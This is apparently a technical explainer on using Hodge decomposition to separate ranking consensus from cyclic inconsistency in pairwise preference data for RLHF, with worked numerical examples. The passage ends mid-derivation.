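# Separating consensus from annotator disagreement in pairwise preference data with Hodge decomposition

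## What do pairwise preference data contain besides a ranking?

In pairwise preference data, an annotator (a person or an AI model) compares two items, such as essays, products or chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Most people who collect these choices want to rank all the items, and with enough choices they usually can. But the choices almost never fit a ranking perfectly. Hodge decomposition measures the fit by splitting the averaged choices into a part that a ranking explains and a part made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An additional model then attributes some of the misfit to individual annotators.

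### From one choice to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising, giving a reason and promising a date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The annotator prefers the polite response, and the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

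Annotation tasks often ask how strongly a person prefers an answer, as well as which one they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about their users, participants saw two answers to one of their own past queries side by side. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on the chatbot Claude that had no middle option, so annotators had to favor one answer. Lambert adds that nearly everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

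Averaging several annotators' choices on the same pair gives a margin y_ij, which measures how strongly they prefer item i to item j. It can be, for example, the share of votes for i minus the share for j. If seven in ten annotators choose the polite email over the rude one, the polite email's margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the rude email's is −0.4.

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they use preference data as a proxy, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses annotators' choices to train a chatbot. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that chosen ones tend to score above rejected ones. Then the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers,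 and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. No annotator looks at these new answers, so the annotators' preferences and mistakes reach the language model only through the single score the reward model gives each answer.

### Why one score per item cannot produce a cycle

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a score θ_i and sets

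P(an annotator prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.69 gives odds of about two to one, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, because the differences stay the same. In RLHF the items are responses to the same prompt, and the reward model supplies the scores.

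Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each item's score plus a random disturbance and picks the item with the larger total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The model allows for only one kind of disagreement, in which two annotators share the same underlying scores but choose differently because they drew different disturbances.

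A preference is transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, breaks this rule. No set of scores can produce a cycle. If most annotators prefer A to B, then θ_A has to exceed θ_B, so a cycle would require θ_A > θ_B > θ_C > θ_A, which is impossible. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises this as an objection to the scalar reward models of RLHF.

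Adding the score differences around the loop shows how large the failure is. The sum (θ_A − θ_B) + (θ_B − θ_C) + (θ_C − θ_A) is zero for any scores. But if two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, matching those rates would require each difference to be 0.69 and the sum to be about 2.08. With equally many labels on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

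### Where the misfit comes from

Random error is the source that Bradley–Terry allows for. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that people who repeatedly choose between the same two options often vary their choice, even without any systematic change of taste. In the memory study, ten of the participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, and they preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with close calls being less stable.

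Cycles also arise easily when responses are close in quality. If an annotator finds three responses equally good and picks at random on each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, lists near ties between answers of similar substance but different style among the common settings for cycles. Sometimes an annotator may have no underlying preference for error to distort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one annotator rated the identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

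Careless labelling can look much the same in the data, but it comes from the annotator rather than the difficulty of the choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In PRISM, one annotator gave the same reply scores of 47 and 1. The reply only repeated the prompt, so the 47 suggests that the annotator had not read it. Carelessness doesn't always average out. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response adds random noise if the software shuffles the sides, but a spurious preference if it doesn't.

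Ghafouri and colleagues rejected inattention as the explanation for most of the inconsistency, because inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and judged unambiguous items consistently.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of the comparisons. These figures alone don't establish that the experts had different preferences. Participants in the memory study, which used a different task, agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. Without repeat judgments from the same experts, we can't tell how much of the 29% disagreement comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

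*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the disputed pairs. In two datasets with several annotators per pair, it found diverging preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical depth or a prompt with two reasonable readings. This is decent evidence that much of the disagreement is sincere. But the study inferred the causes from the texts and used existing labels, so it could not check whether an annotator would make the same choice twice.

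Sincere differences between people can make majority preferences form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is transitive. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three annotators, whose rankings, best first, are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every margin around the cycle is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the majority preferences don't give the group a consistent ranking. This is an example of the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts.

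Finally, one person can go round in a circle when weighing several criteria. Tversky imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. The employer picks the brighter of two applicants if the gap is large enough to trust, and the more experienced one otherwise. Take three applicants, and measure intelligence in units of the largest gap the employer ignores:

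| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A and B are too close in intelligence for it to decide between them, so A wins on experience. B beats C for the same reason. But C is two units more intelligent than A, which is enough to decide the comparison, so C beats A. The rule is sensible at every step, and an annotator follows the same rule when they prefer the clearly more accurate answer, or the better-written one when accuracy is close. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the general explanation that cycles in human preferences arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

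Researchers disagree about whether individuals regularly make intransitive choices. Tversky built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell, screened 18 students for signs of intransitivity, and had eight of them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose each gamble over the next, which had a slightly smaller prize and slightly better odds, in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the first gamble over the last in only 15%. Six of the eight students violated transitivity, five of them at a statistically significant level.

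Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reconsidered these data along with more than 20 other studies and found them largely consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next. They give the example of a dissertation adviser who always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her rankings on the three days match those of Condorcet's three voters. Under the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues test, a mixture of transitive rankings cannot produce an even three-way cycle stronger than two thirds on each pair, so a stronger one would require someone whose preferences were cyclic at some moment. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*,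 later designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they allowed for transitive explanations, so people probably do sometimes have cyclic preferences. But these experimenters chose their gambles to provoke cycles, and the results give no rate for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers.

### Why it matters which source is at work

More labels reduce random error. With 100 independent labels on an evenly split pair, the vote share is typically off by about five percentage points; with 10,000, by about half a point. But even 10,000 labels from Condorcet's three equal camps of voters would not remove the cycle in their majority preferences. They would only confirm that it is real.

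The standard remedies for careless annotators are questions with known answers, retraining, and removal of bad labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that the first is difficult because preferences often have no correct answer. If people want different things, removing the minority's labels destroys real information, and the developer has to decide whom the model should serve or else train it to serve different users differently. If individual annotators are weighing several criteria at once, it may help to ask about accuracy and tone separately. Another option is to train a model that predicts the choice on each pair directly, without scoring each response.

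In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This improved the data if those annotators were careless, but removed real views if they were more permissive people who found the cases hard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model. They also discuss the objection that a Bradley–Terry model with extra parameters for each annotator could account for these differences. They agree that such models are available, but argue that labels with no information about values need different treatment from labels that depend on how the question was framed, and that a single noise term doesn't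 separate the two.

A fitted ranking is no help in telling the sources apart. Take three responses, with equally many labels on each pair, and four groups of annotators:

| What the annotators do | Share preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | Margin on each of these pairs | Fitted Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all three equally good and choose at random | 50% | 0 | all equal |
| Click the left-hand response unread, with the sides shuffled | 50% | 0 | all equal |
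| Hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB in equal numbers | 67% | 1/3 | all equal |
| Follow the rule of Tversky's employer | 100% | 1 | all equal |

In all four cases, anyone who looks only at the scores will conclude that the three responses are equally good. If a fourth response is added that nearly everyone rejects, the result looks even more reliable, with one bad response at the bottom and three good ones tied at the top. The pairwise margins distinguish the two cyclic groups from the two that are guessing, but distinguishing the people who could not decide from those who did not read the responses requires knowing who gave which label.

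Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced Hodge decomposition to ranking problems in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. They argued that a ranking alone gives an incomplete picture of the data and should come with a "certificate of reliability". They also warned against treating cycles as mere error, since a cycle may reflect what people actually prefer. Before training a model on any set of comparisons, it is therefore worth asking how much of the data is consensus and what the rest is.

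## How does Hodge decomposition split comparisons into a ranking and two kinds of cycle?

Hodge decomposition works on a comparison graph, in which each item is a point and an edge joins each pair of items that annotators compared. Each edge has a margin y_ij and a weight w_ij, which is usually the number of labels on that pair. Margins have a direction, so y_ji = −y_ij. The margins on all the edges together are called the edge flow.

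In this example, annotators compared six pairs drawn from five items, A to E. Each pair has the same number of labels, so every weight can be 1. A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and A beats C by 0.3. C beats D by 0.5, D beats E by 0.5, and A beats E by 0.5. Nobody compared the other four pairs. The graph therefore has one triangle, ABC, and one four-item loop, ACDE, which share the edge AC.

Every margin favors the item that comes earlier in the alphabet, so the order ABCDE agrees with all six comparisons. But no set of scores can match the sizes of all the margins. If one did, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 1.2, but the actual lead is 0.3.

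### Gradient, divergence and curl

To describe such clashes, Jiang and colleagues took three operations from vector calculus, the mathematics of fluids and electric fields.

The gradient turns scores into margins. Given a score θ_i for each item, it puts the difference on each edge:

(grad θ)_ij = θ_i − θ_j

An edge flow of this form is one that a ranking explains completely. (Jiang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their formulas have the opposite sign.)

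The divergence turns margins into one number per item, by adding up the item's weighted margins against everything it met:

(div y)_i = Σ_j w_ij y_ij

If the margins are differences in vote share and the weights are label counts, an item's divergence is the votes for it minus the votes against it. In the example, the divergence is 1.4 for A, 0 for B, −0.4 for C, 0 for D and −1 for E.

The curl gives one number per triangle, the sum of the margins around it:

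(curl y)_ijk = y_ij + y_jk + y_ki

For ABC the curl is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. If the margins came from scores, the sum around this or any other loop would be zero.

Exchange rates are a practical example of zero curl. Let the margin between two currencies be the logarithm of their exchange rate. If the margins around a triangle of currencies, such as dollars to euros to yen and back to dollars, did not add up to zero, a trader could profit by exchanging money around it in one direction. Jiang and colleagues took the rates between seven currencies on one day in November 2007 and found zero curl on every triangle, up to the precision of the computer. The margins are differences between scores, where each currency's score is the logarithm of its value.

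The curl covers only triangles in which annotators compared all three pairs. In the example, the sum around the longer loop, from A to C to D to E and back to A, is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8. No scores could produce that sum either, but the curl doesn't cover it because the loop isn't a triangle, so the decomposition needs a second kind of cycle.

### The three components

The theorem that Jiang and colleagues apply says that every edge flow splits in exactly one way into three parts:

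y = ranking component + local cyclic component + global cyclic component

The ranking component is the gradient of a set of scores. The local cyclic component is a sum of circulations around triangles. With equal weights, a circulation has the same value on each edge around the triangle, such as 0.3 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. The global cyclic component has zero divergence at every item and zero curl on every triangle, so no part of it comes from scores or from circulations around triangles. Mathematicians call these the gradient, curl and harmonic components.

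In the example, the scores are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 for A to E, and the margins split as follows:

| Pair | Margin | Ranking | Local cyclic | Global cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| C over D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D over E | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A over E | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
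| Energy | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The three components add up to the margin in every row. The local component is a circulation of 0.3 around ABC. In the global component, a flow of 0.3 runs from C through D and E to A, then splits on its way back to C, with 0.2 going directly and 0.1 going through B. This is the only split that gives triangle ABC zero curl.

The last row gives the energy, the weighted sum of the squared margins. The energies of the components also add up exactly (0.96 + 0.27 + 0.33 = 1.56). The ranking component has 62% of the energy, and this percentage is the ranking share. Jiang and colleagues call the other 38% the cyclicity ratio.

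The squares add up like this because the three components are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so Pythagoras's theorem applies. Two edge flows are orthogonal if the products of their values on each edge, multiplied by that edge's weight, sum to zero. For the ranking and local columns, that sum is 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.12 = 0.

The general proof is short. Multiply the gradient of any scores θ by any other flow c, and collect the terms that contain each item's score:

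Σ_edges w_ij (θ_i − θ_j) c_ij = Σ_i θ_i (div c)_i

If c has zero divergence at every item, the right-hand side is zero whatever the scores are. The global component has zero divergence by definition. A circulation around a triangle also has zero divergence, because each item gains on one edge exactly what it loses on the next. Both cyclic components are therefore orthogonal to the ranking component. The same rearrangement, done triangle by triangle, shows that the product of a triangle circulation with any flow equals the circulation's size times the flow's curl on that triangle. The global component has zero curl, so it is also orthogonal to the local component.

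*Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015), an introduction that requires only linear algebra, shows that this decomposition follows from the single fact that the curl of a gradient is zero. Any two matrices whose product is zero give a decomposition of the same kind. The theorem does not depend on how people form preferences, and the split is exact for any numbers, including random ones.

### Finding the scores

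HodgeRank, the usual name for the method of finding the ranking component, chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the margins. It minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ_edges w_ij (θ_i − θ_j − y_ij)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per item:

Σ_j w_ij (θ_i − θ_j) = (div y)_i

In matrix form this is Lθ = div y, where L is the graph Laplacian, with each item's total weight on the diagonal and −w_ij in entry (i, j) for each compared pair. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the scores are usually made to sum to zero. If the graph is disconnected, each component has its own free constant, and the data don't determine how items in different components compare.

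In the example the five equations are:

- A: 3θ_A − θ_B − θ_C − θ_E = 1.4
- B: 2θ_B − θ_A − θ_C = 0
- C: 3θ_C − θ_A − θ_B − θ_D = −0.4
- D: 2θ_D − θ_C − θ_E = 0
- E: 2θ_E − θ_A − θ_D = −1

The second equation puts B halfway between A and C, and the fourth puts D halfway between C and E. Substituting these into the other equations gives scores spaced 0.2 apart.

Dividing an item's equation by its total weight shows that its score equals its average margin plus the average score of the items it was compared with. A's average margin is 1.4/3 = 0.47, and the items it was compared with have an average score of −0.07, so A scores 0.40. This correction for the strength of an item's opponents matters when annotators skip some pairs. By average margin alone, C (−0.13) would rank below D (0), even though C beat D, because C was compared with A and B, while D was compared only with C and E.

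### Separating the two kinds of cycle

Subtracting the ranking component from the margins leaves a residual: 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, −0.1 for A over C, 0.3 for C over D, 0.3 for D over E and −0.3 for A over E. The equations for the scores ensure that this residual has zero divergence at every item.

A second least-squares fit finds the local component by choosing a circulation for each triangle so that their sum is as close as possible to the residual. With one triangle and equal weights, the circulation is a third of the curl, 0.9/3 = 0.3. When triangles share edges, changing one circulation alters the fit of its neighbors, so all of them must be solved for together. What remains is the global component. It has zero curl on every triangle, because otherwise adjusting that triangle's circulation would have improved the fit. Jiang and colleagues note, as does Lim, that the second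 fit can use the original margins instead of the residual, because the ranking component has no curl and so doesn't affect the result.

Unequal weights change how the misfit is divided among the pairs. Suppose annotators compared only A, B and C, with the same margins of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.3 for A over C, but gave 80 labels to each of the first two pairs and 20 to the third. The residual times the number of labels is then equal around the cycle, at 12 votes per edge, so the residual is 12/80 = 0.15 on each of the first two edges and 12/20 = 0.6 on the third. The fitted ranking has A ahead of C by 0.9, three times the measured margin, because the pair with the fewest labels is adjusted most.

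Solving for the scores of n items takes, at worst, a number of steps proportional to n³. The second fit can take much longer because n items can form about n³/6 triangles, and Jiang and colleagues put its worst case at n⁹. Real graphs are usually sparser, and good software uses that to run faster. In timings from *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010), on a graph with 100 items, 2,400 edges and 24,497 triangles, the scores took less than 0.002 seconds and the second fit took between 2.6 and 22 seconds, depending on how the program set up the problem. Anyone who wants only the ranking share can skip the second fit, since the residual from the first already contains everything that isn't ranking.

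### Inconsistent numbers without a preference cycle

The example has a cyclicity ratio of 38%, even though its comparisons contain no cycle. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. The "cyclic" components measure how far the margins are from adding up, and margins can fail to add up even when every comparison agrees with one ranking. Jiang and colleagues distinguish inconsistency, a nonzero sum around a loop, from intransitivity, an actual cycle of preferences.

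The gap between the two can be very wide. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, study tournaments, where a margin is the log-odds that one competitor beats another (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). They measure the cyclic part by the square root of its energy. In the first of these three cases there is no preference cycle, and in the other two there is:

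| Chance that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Preference cycle? | Size of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 49% | no | 5.3 |
| 51%, 51%, 51% | yes | 0.07 |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | yes | 8.0 |

The first case has a far larger cyclic part than the second, although only the second contains a preference cycle. Older measures of intransitivity order these two cases the opposite way. Kendall's index counts the triangles that form preference cycles, and Slater's counts the fewest comparisons one would have to reverse to remove all cycles. Both use only the direction of each preference, so they give the first case zero and the second and third cases the same value.

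Strang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure changes smoothly with the data. A shift from 49% to 51% in the votes on one pair can create a preference cycle, but it barely changes the decomposition. This smoothness is a good reason to prefer the Hodge measure when votes are noisy, but it doesn't justify treating a large cyclic component as evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

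For three items with equal weights, some algebra shows that a cyclicity ratio above two thirds guarantees a preference cycle, and a ratio of one third or less rules one out. Between those limits, there may or may not be a cycle. The first case in the table has a ratio of 66%, just below the upper limit. It is safest to check the directions of the margins as well as the size of the components.

### What makes a cycle local or global

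Whether an inconsistency counts as one kind of cycle or the other depends on which pairs annotators compared. Suppose someone also compares A with D and finds a margin of m. The loop of four then splits into two triangles, ACD and ADE, with curls of 0.8 − m and m. These add up to 0.8 for any m, so the inconsistency is still there, but it is now in the triangles and the global component is zero.

On a complete graph, where annotators have compared every pair, there is therefore no global component. There is also none if one item, such as a standard reference answer, has been compared with all the others, because any loop then splits into triangles through that item. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) report in *Robust Statistical Ranking* that about n log n randomly chosen pairs are enough to connect n items, and about n^(3/2) are enough to avoid global cycles. These are growth rates, not exact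 thresholds. For 100 items, they give about 460 and 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when inconsistency is local, a ranking can be reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. They imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for caviar, foie gras and truffles, or for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but who nearly all prefer the first group to the second. When the local component is large and the global one is small, they would trust the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items but not that of the 27th, 28th and 29th.

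A large local component can come from inconsistent comparisons among neighbors in the ranking, but its size doesn't establish this. A triangle can also join the first, fiftieth and last items. On a complete graph, even a cycle through all 100 items counts as local, because it is a sum of triangles. Checking whether the inconsistency lies among neighbors requires looking at which triangles have large curls.

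Strang and colleagues object to separating local cycles from global ones. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and nobody compared the other two pairs, the curl is zero because there are no triangles. They find that unintuitive, see no fundamental difference between short and long loops, and define the curl over loops of every length. Their decomposition has just two parts, ranking and cyclic, which is usually enough for judging a ranking. Separating local and global cycles is more useful for planning further comparisons. A large global component indicates loops that a few more comparisons would break into triangles, and the new curls would show where the conflict is.

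The global component doesn't reliably show which comparisons conflict, since it tends to spread over almost every edge. In the example it is nonzero on all six. Jiang and colleagues propose changing it only by adding or subtracting circulations around triangles, to find the flow with the smallest sum of absolute values. Here that means removing a circulation of 0.1 from ABC. This leaves 0.3 on each edge of the loop from A to C to D to E and back to A, and zero on the two edges at B.

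### When the scores are Borda scores

When every pair has been compared equally often, the scores need no matrix at all. Each item then has n − 1 opponents, and with all weights equal to 1 its equation is

(n − 1)θ_i − Σ_{j≠i} θ_j = Σ_{j≠i} y_ij

Because the scores sum to zero, the other items' scores add up to −θ_i. The left-hand side becomes nθ_i, so

θ_i = (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} y_ij

This is the item's Borda score, its average margin against all the others, multiplied by (n − 1)/n. (If all pairs share a weight other than 1, the weight cancels from both sides.) Because (n − 1)/n is the same for every item, the HodgeRank and Borda scores give the same ranking. For A, B and C alone, with margins of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.3 for A over C, the Borda scores are 0.45, 0 and −0.45, and the HodgeRank scores are 0.3, 0 and −0.3.

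The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in 1781 that gives an item one point for every item a voter places below it. When every voter ranks every item, adding up these points gives the same order as averaging margins. HodgeRank can thus be seen as Borda's rule extended to data in which annotators skipped many pairs and labelled others many times.

It also inherits the rule's best-known weakness. Suppose three annotators rank three answers ABC and two rank them BCA. Three of the five prefer A to both B and C, while all five prefer B to C. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1 for B over C, and the scores are 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.40 for C. B comes first because it beats C by so much, although most annotators prefer A to either alternative. If C were removed, A would come first.

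This problem affects one-score models generally. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show it in the Elo ratings of chess players, which use the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. In their example, the first player beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second almost always beats the third. There is no cycle, but over a wide range of winning chances the second player gets a higher rating than the first, so the ratings predict the wrong winner when those two meet. When all pairs play equally often, a logistic fit orders players by their total share of wins, as Borda's rule does. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one, which corrects the error in this example.

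Whether B or A should come first depends on what the ranking is for. If the aim is to pick the answer that would beat every other in a vote, the scores are misleading. If strength of preference matters and the margins measure it, B's large lead over C is a reason to put B first. But the margins may not measure strength, because a unanimous vote for B over C could come from five annotators who each prefer B only mildly.

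### Turning votes into margins

The decomposition takes margins as given, and there are several ways to produce them. Jiang and colleagues list four:

| Conversion | Margin of i over j | What leaves the margins unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating difference | average of (rating of i − rating of j) | an annotator adds a constant to all their ratings |
| Mean log ratio of ratings | average of log(rating of i / rating of j) | an annotator multiplies all their ratings by a constant |
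| Difference in vote share | share preferring i − share preferring j | any change to the ratings that keeps their order |
| Log-odds | log(share preferring i / share preferring j) | any change to the ratings that keeps their order |

The first two require each annotator to rate items on a scale, while the last two need only choices and so lose information when ratings exist. Jiang and colleagues point out that five stars against one then counts the same as three stars against two.

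Whether a cycle appears at all can depend on this choice. Suppose the three annotators from Condorcet's paradox, who rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB, each rate their favorite 3, their second choice 2 and their last choice 1. Every item has an average rating of 2, so the mean rating differences are all zero. Converting the same ratings to vote shares gives a pure cycle with margins of 1/3. More generally, if every annotator rates every item, the average difference between two items' ratings equals the difference between their average ratings. The first conversion then gives a ranking share of 100% however much the annotators disagree, unless all the mean differences are zero, as here, and there is no energy to divide.

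When annotators only pick the item they prefer, the main decision is whether to measure preferences with vote shares or log-odds. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that 73% of annotators prefer the first to the second, 73% prefer the second to the third, and 88% prefer the first to the third. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The differences in vote share are 0.462, 0.462 and 0.762, so their curl is about 0.16. This curl is nonzero even though the preferences contain no cycle, because a difference in vote share cannot exceed 1, however far apart the items' scores are.

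The mistake is small here, with less than 1% of the energy in the cyclic component. The reverse can also happen. If 70%, 70% and 90% of annotators prefer the first item of each pair, the vote-share margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up exactly, while the log-odds have a curl of −0.50. Each scale matches a different assumption about how score differences turn into votes. Strang and colleagues prove that log-odds sum to zero around every loop exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the cyclic components of log-odds measure departure from that model, whatever the cause.

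In the five-item example, the choice of scale makes little difference. Treating the margins as vote shares and converting them to log-odds lowers the ranking share from 62% to 60%, and the order stays the same. Any real dataset is worth checking on both scales, and a conclusion that changes between them calls for caution.

*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) puts these conversions into one scheme. Each uses a curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and inverts it to turn an observed vote share into a margin. The logistic curve gives log-odds, a straight line gives differences in vote share, and the bell curve's cumulative probabilities give the Thurstone–Mosteller model. A fourth option, the angular transform, uses a sine curve, so the margin is the arcsine of the difference in vote share. With m labels on a pair,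 the variance of this margin is about 1/m whatever the vote share, so it is right to weight each pair by its number of labels. For log-odds, the variance is about 4/m on an evenly split pair but 21/m when the vote is 95% to 5%, so weighting by labels alone gives lopsided pairs too much weight. On a unanimous pair the log-odds are infinite, so an analyst has to adjust them, for example by adding half a vote to each side.

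If the votes don't show how strongly annotators prefer one item to another, no conversion can recover that information. If every annotator ranks n items in the same order and labels every pair, all the vote-share margins are 1. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, so they predict a margin of only 2/n between neighbors and almost 2 between the top and the bottom. The ranking share is 2(n + 1)/(3n), which is 89% for three items, 73% for ten, and close to 67% for very many. Complete agreement on a ranking can therefore leave nearly a third of the energy in the "cyclic" component. Log-odds with the half-vote adjustment give the same percentages, because every pair again has the same margin.

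### Kemeny ranking and resistance to outliers

If only the order matters, Kemeny's rule is more direct. It picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. For the five annotators, ABC contradicts four of their 15 pairwise preferences and BAC contradicts five, so A comes first. An item that beats every other by majority always comes first under Kemeny's rule. In the five-item example with scores, the rule returns ABCDE, which agrees with every majority, whereas HodgeRank puts 38% of the energy into cycles.

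Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how the Kemeny and Borda orders are related for complete rankings. Kemeny's first choice always stands above Kemeny's last choice in the Borda order, and Borda's first choice always stands above Borda's last choice in the Kemeny order. Beyond that, the two orders can differ in any way.

Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large case, and most experts believe none exists. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have more than two billion billion. HodgeRank replaces the search through these orders with a set of linear equations and also keeps the sizes of the margins. For a handful of chatbot answers, though, a computer can try every order, so computing time is no reason to avoid Kemeny's rule.

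Least squares has a different weakness, which is that it is sensitive to a few bad numbers. For example, four items A, B, C and D might have scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, with margins on all six pairs that fit them perfectly. If someone enters the margin of A over D as −0.6 instead of 0.6, the HodgeRank scores become 0 for A, 0.1 for B, −0.1 for C and 0 for D. The best and worst items are now tied, and the ranking share has fallen from 100% to 10%.

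The remedy that Jiang and colleagues discuss is to minimize the absolute errors instead of their squares:

Σ_edges w_ij |θ_i − θ_j − y_ij|

This is the l1 version of the method. Squaring gives one error of 1.2 much more weight than several small ones, so least squares shifts all the scores to reduce it. Absolute values don't add this extra weight. In the four-item case, the l1 version recovers the original scores exactly and leaves the whole error of 1.2 on the one bad entry. It requires linear programming, which takes more computation than solving the Laplacian equation but is still practical.

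Xu and colleagues use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. They show that this is equivalent to giving every comparison its own correction term, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. Comparisons with nonzero corrections are the suspected outliers. Xu and colleagues are therefore trying to explain the cyclic part of the decomposition by a small number of bad comparisons.

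The l1 version works when the errors are few and the surrounding comparisons contradict them. It fails for Condorcet's three annotators, whose three margins are all 1/3. Scores that tie all three items leave a total absolute error of 1. Scores of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 leave the same total, all of it on the pair C and A, and two other rankings also leave a total of 1, each with all of the error on one of the other pairs. Because these totals are equal, the l1 version can't choose among the solutions, and software that returns only one may report a clear ranking with a single outlier when the annotators are evenly divided.

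## Does disagreement between annotators appear as cycles?

Only some of the disagreement between annotators appears as cycles. Hodge decomposition starts from margins, which are averages, so when two annotators give opposite labels on the same pair, the labels cancel before the decomposition begins. Two annotators who disagree about every pair may therefore produce no cycles. Cycles appear only when no set of item scores has differences that match the margins on all pairs. This can happen when annotators disagree, but also when they agree completely.

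### The energy that averaging removes

Let y^u_ij be annotator u's label on a pair, +1 for preferring i and −1 for preferring j. The margin y_ij is the average of the w_ij labels on that pair, so each label equals the margin plus a difference from it:

y^u_ij = y_ij + (y^u_ij − y_ij)

Now square both sides and add up over the annotators who labelled the pair. The cross term is 2y_ij times the sum of the differences, and differences from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

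Σ_u (y^u_ij)² = w_ij y_ij² + Σ_u (y^u_ij − y_ij)²

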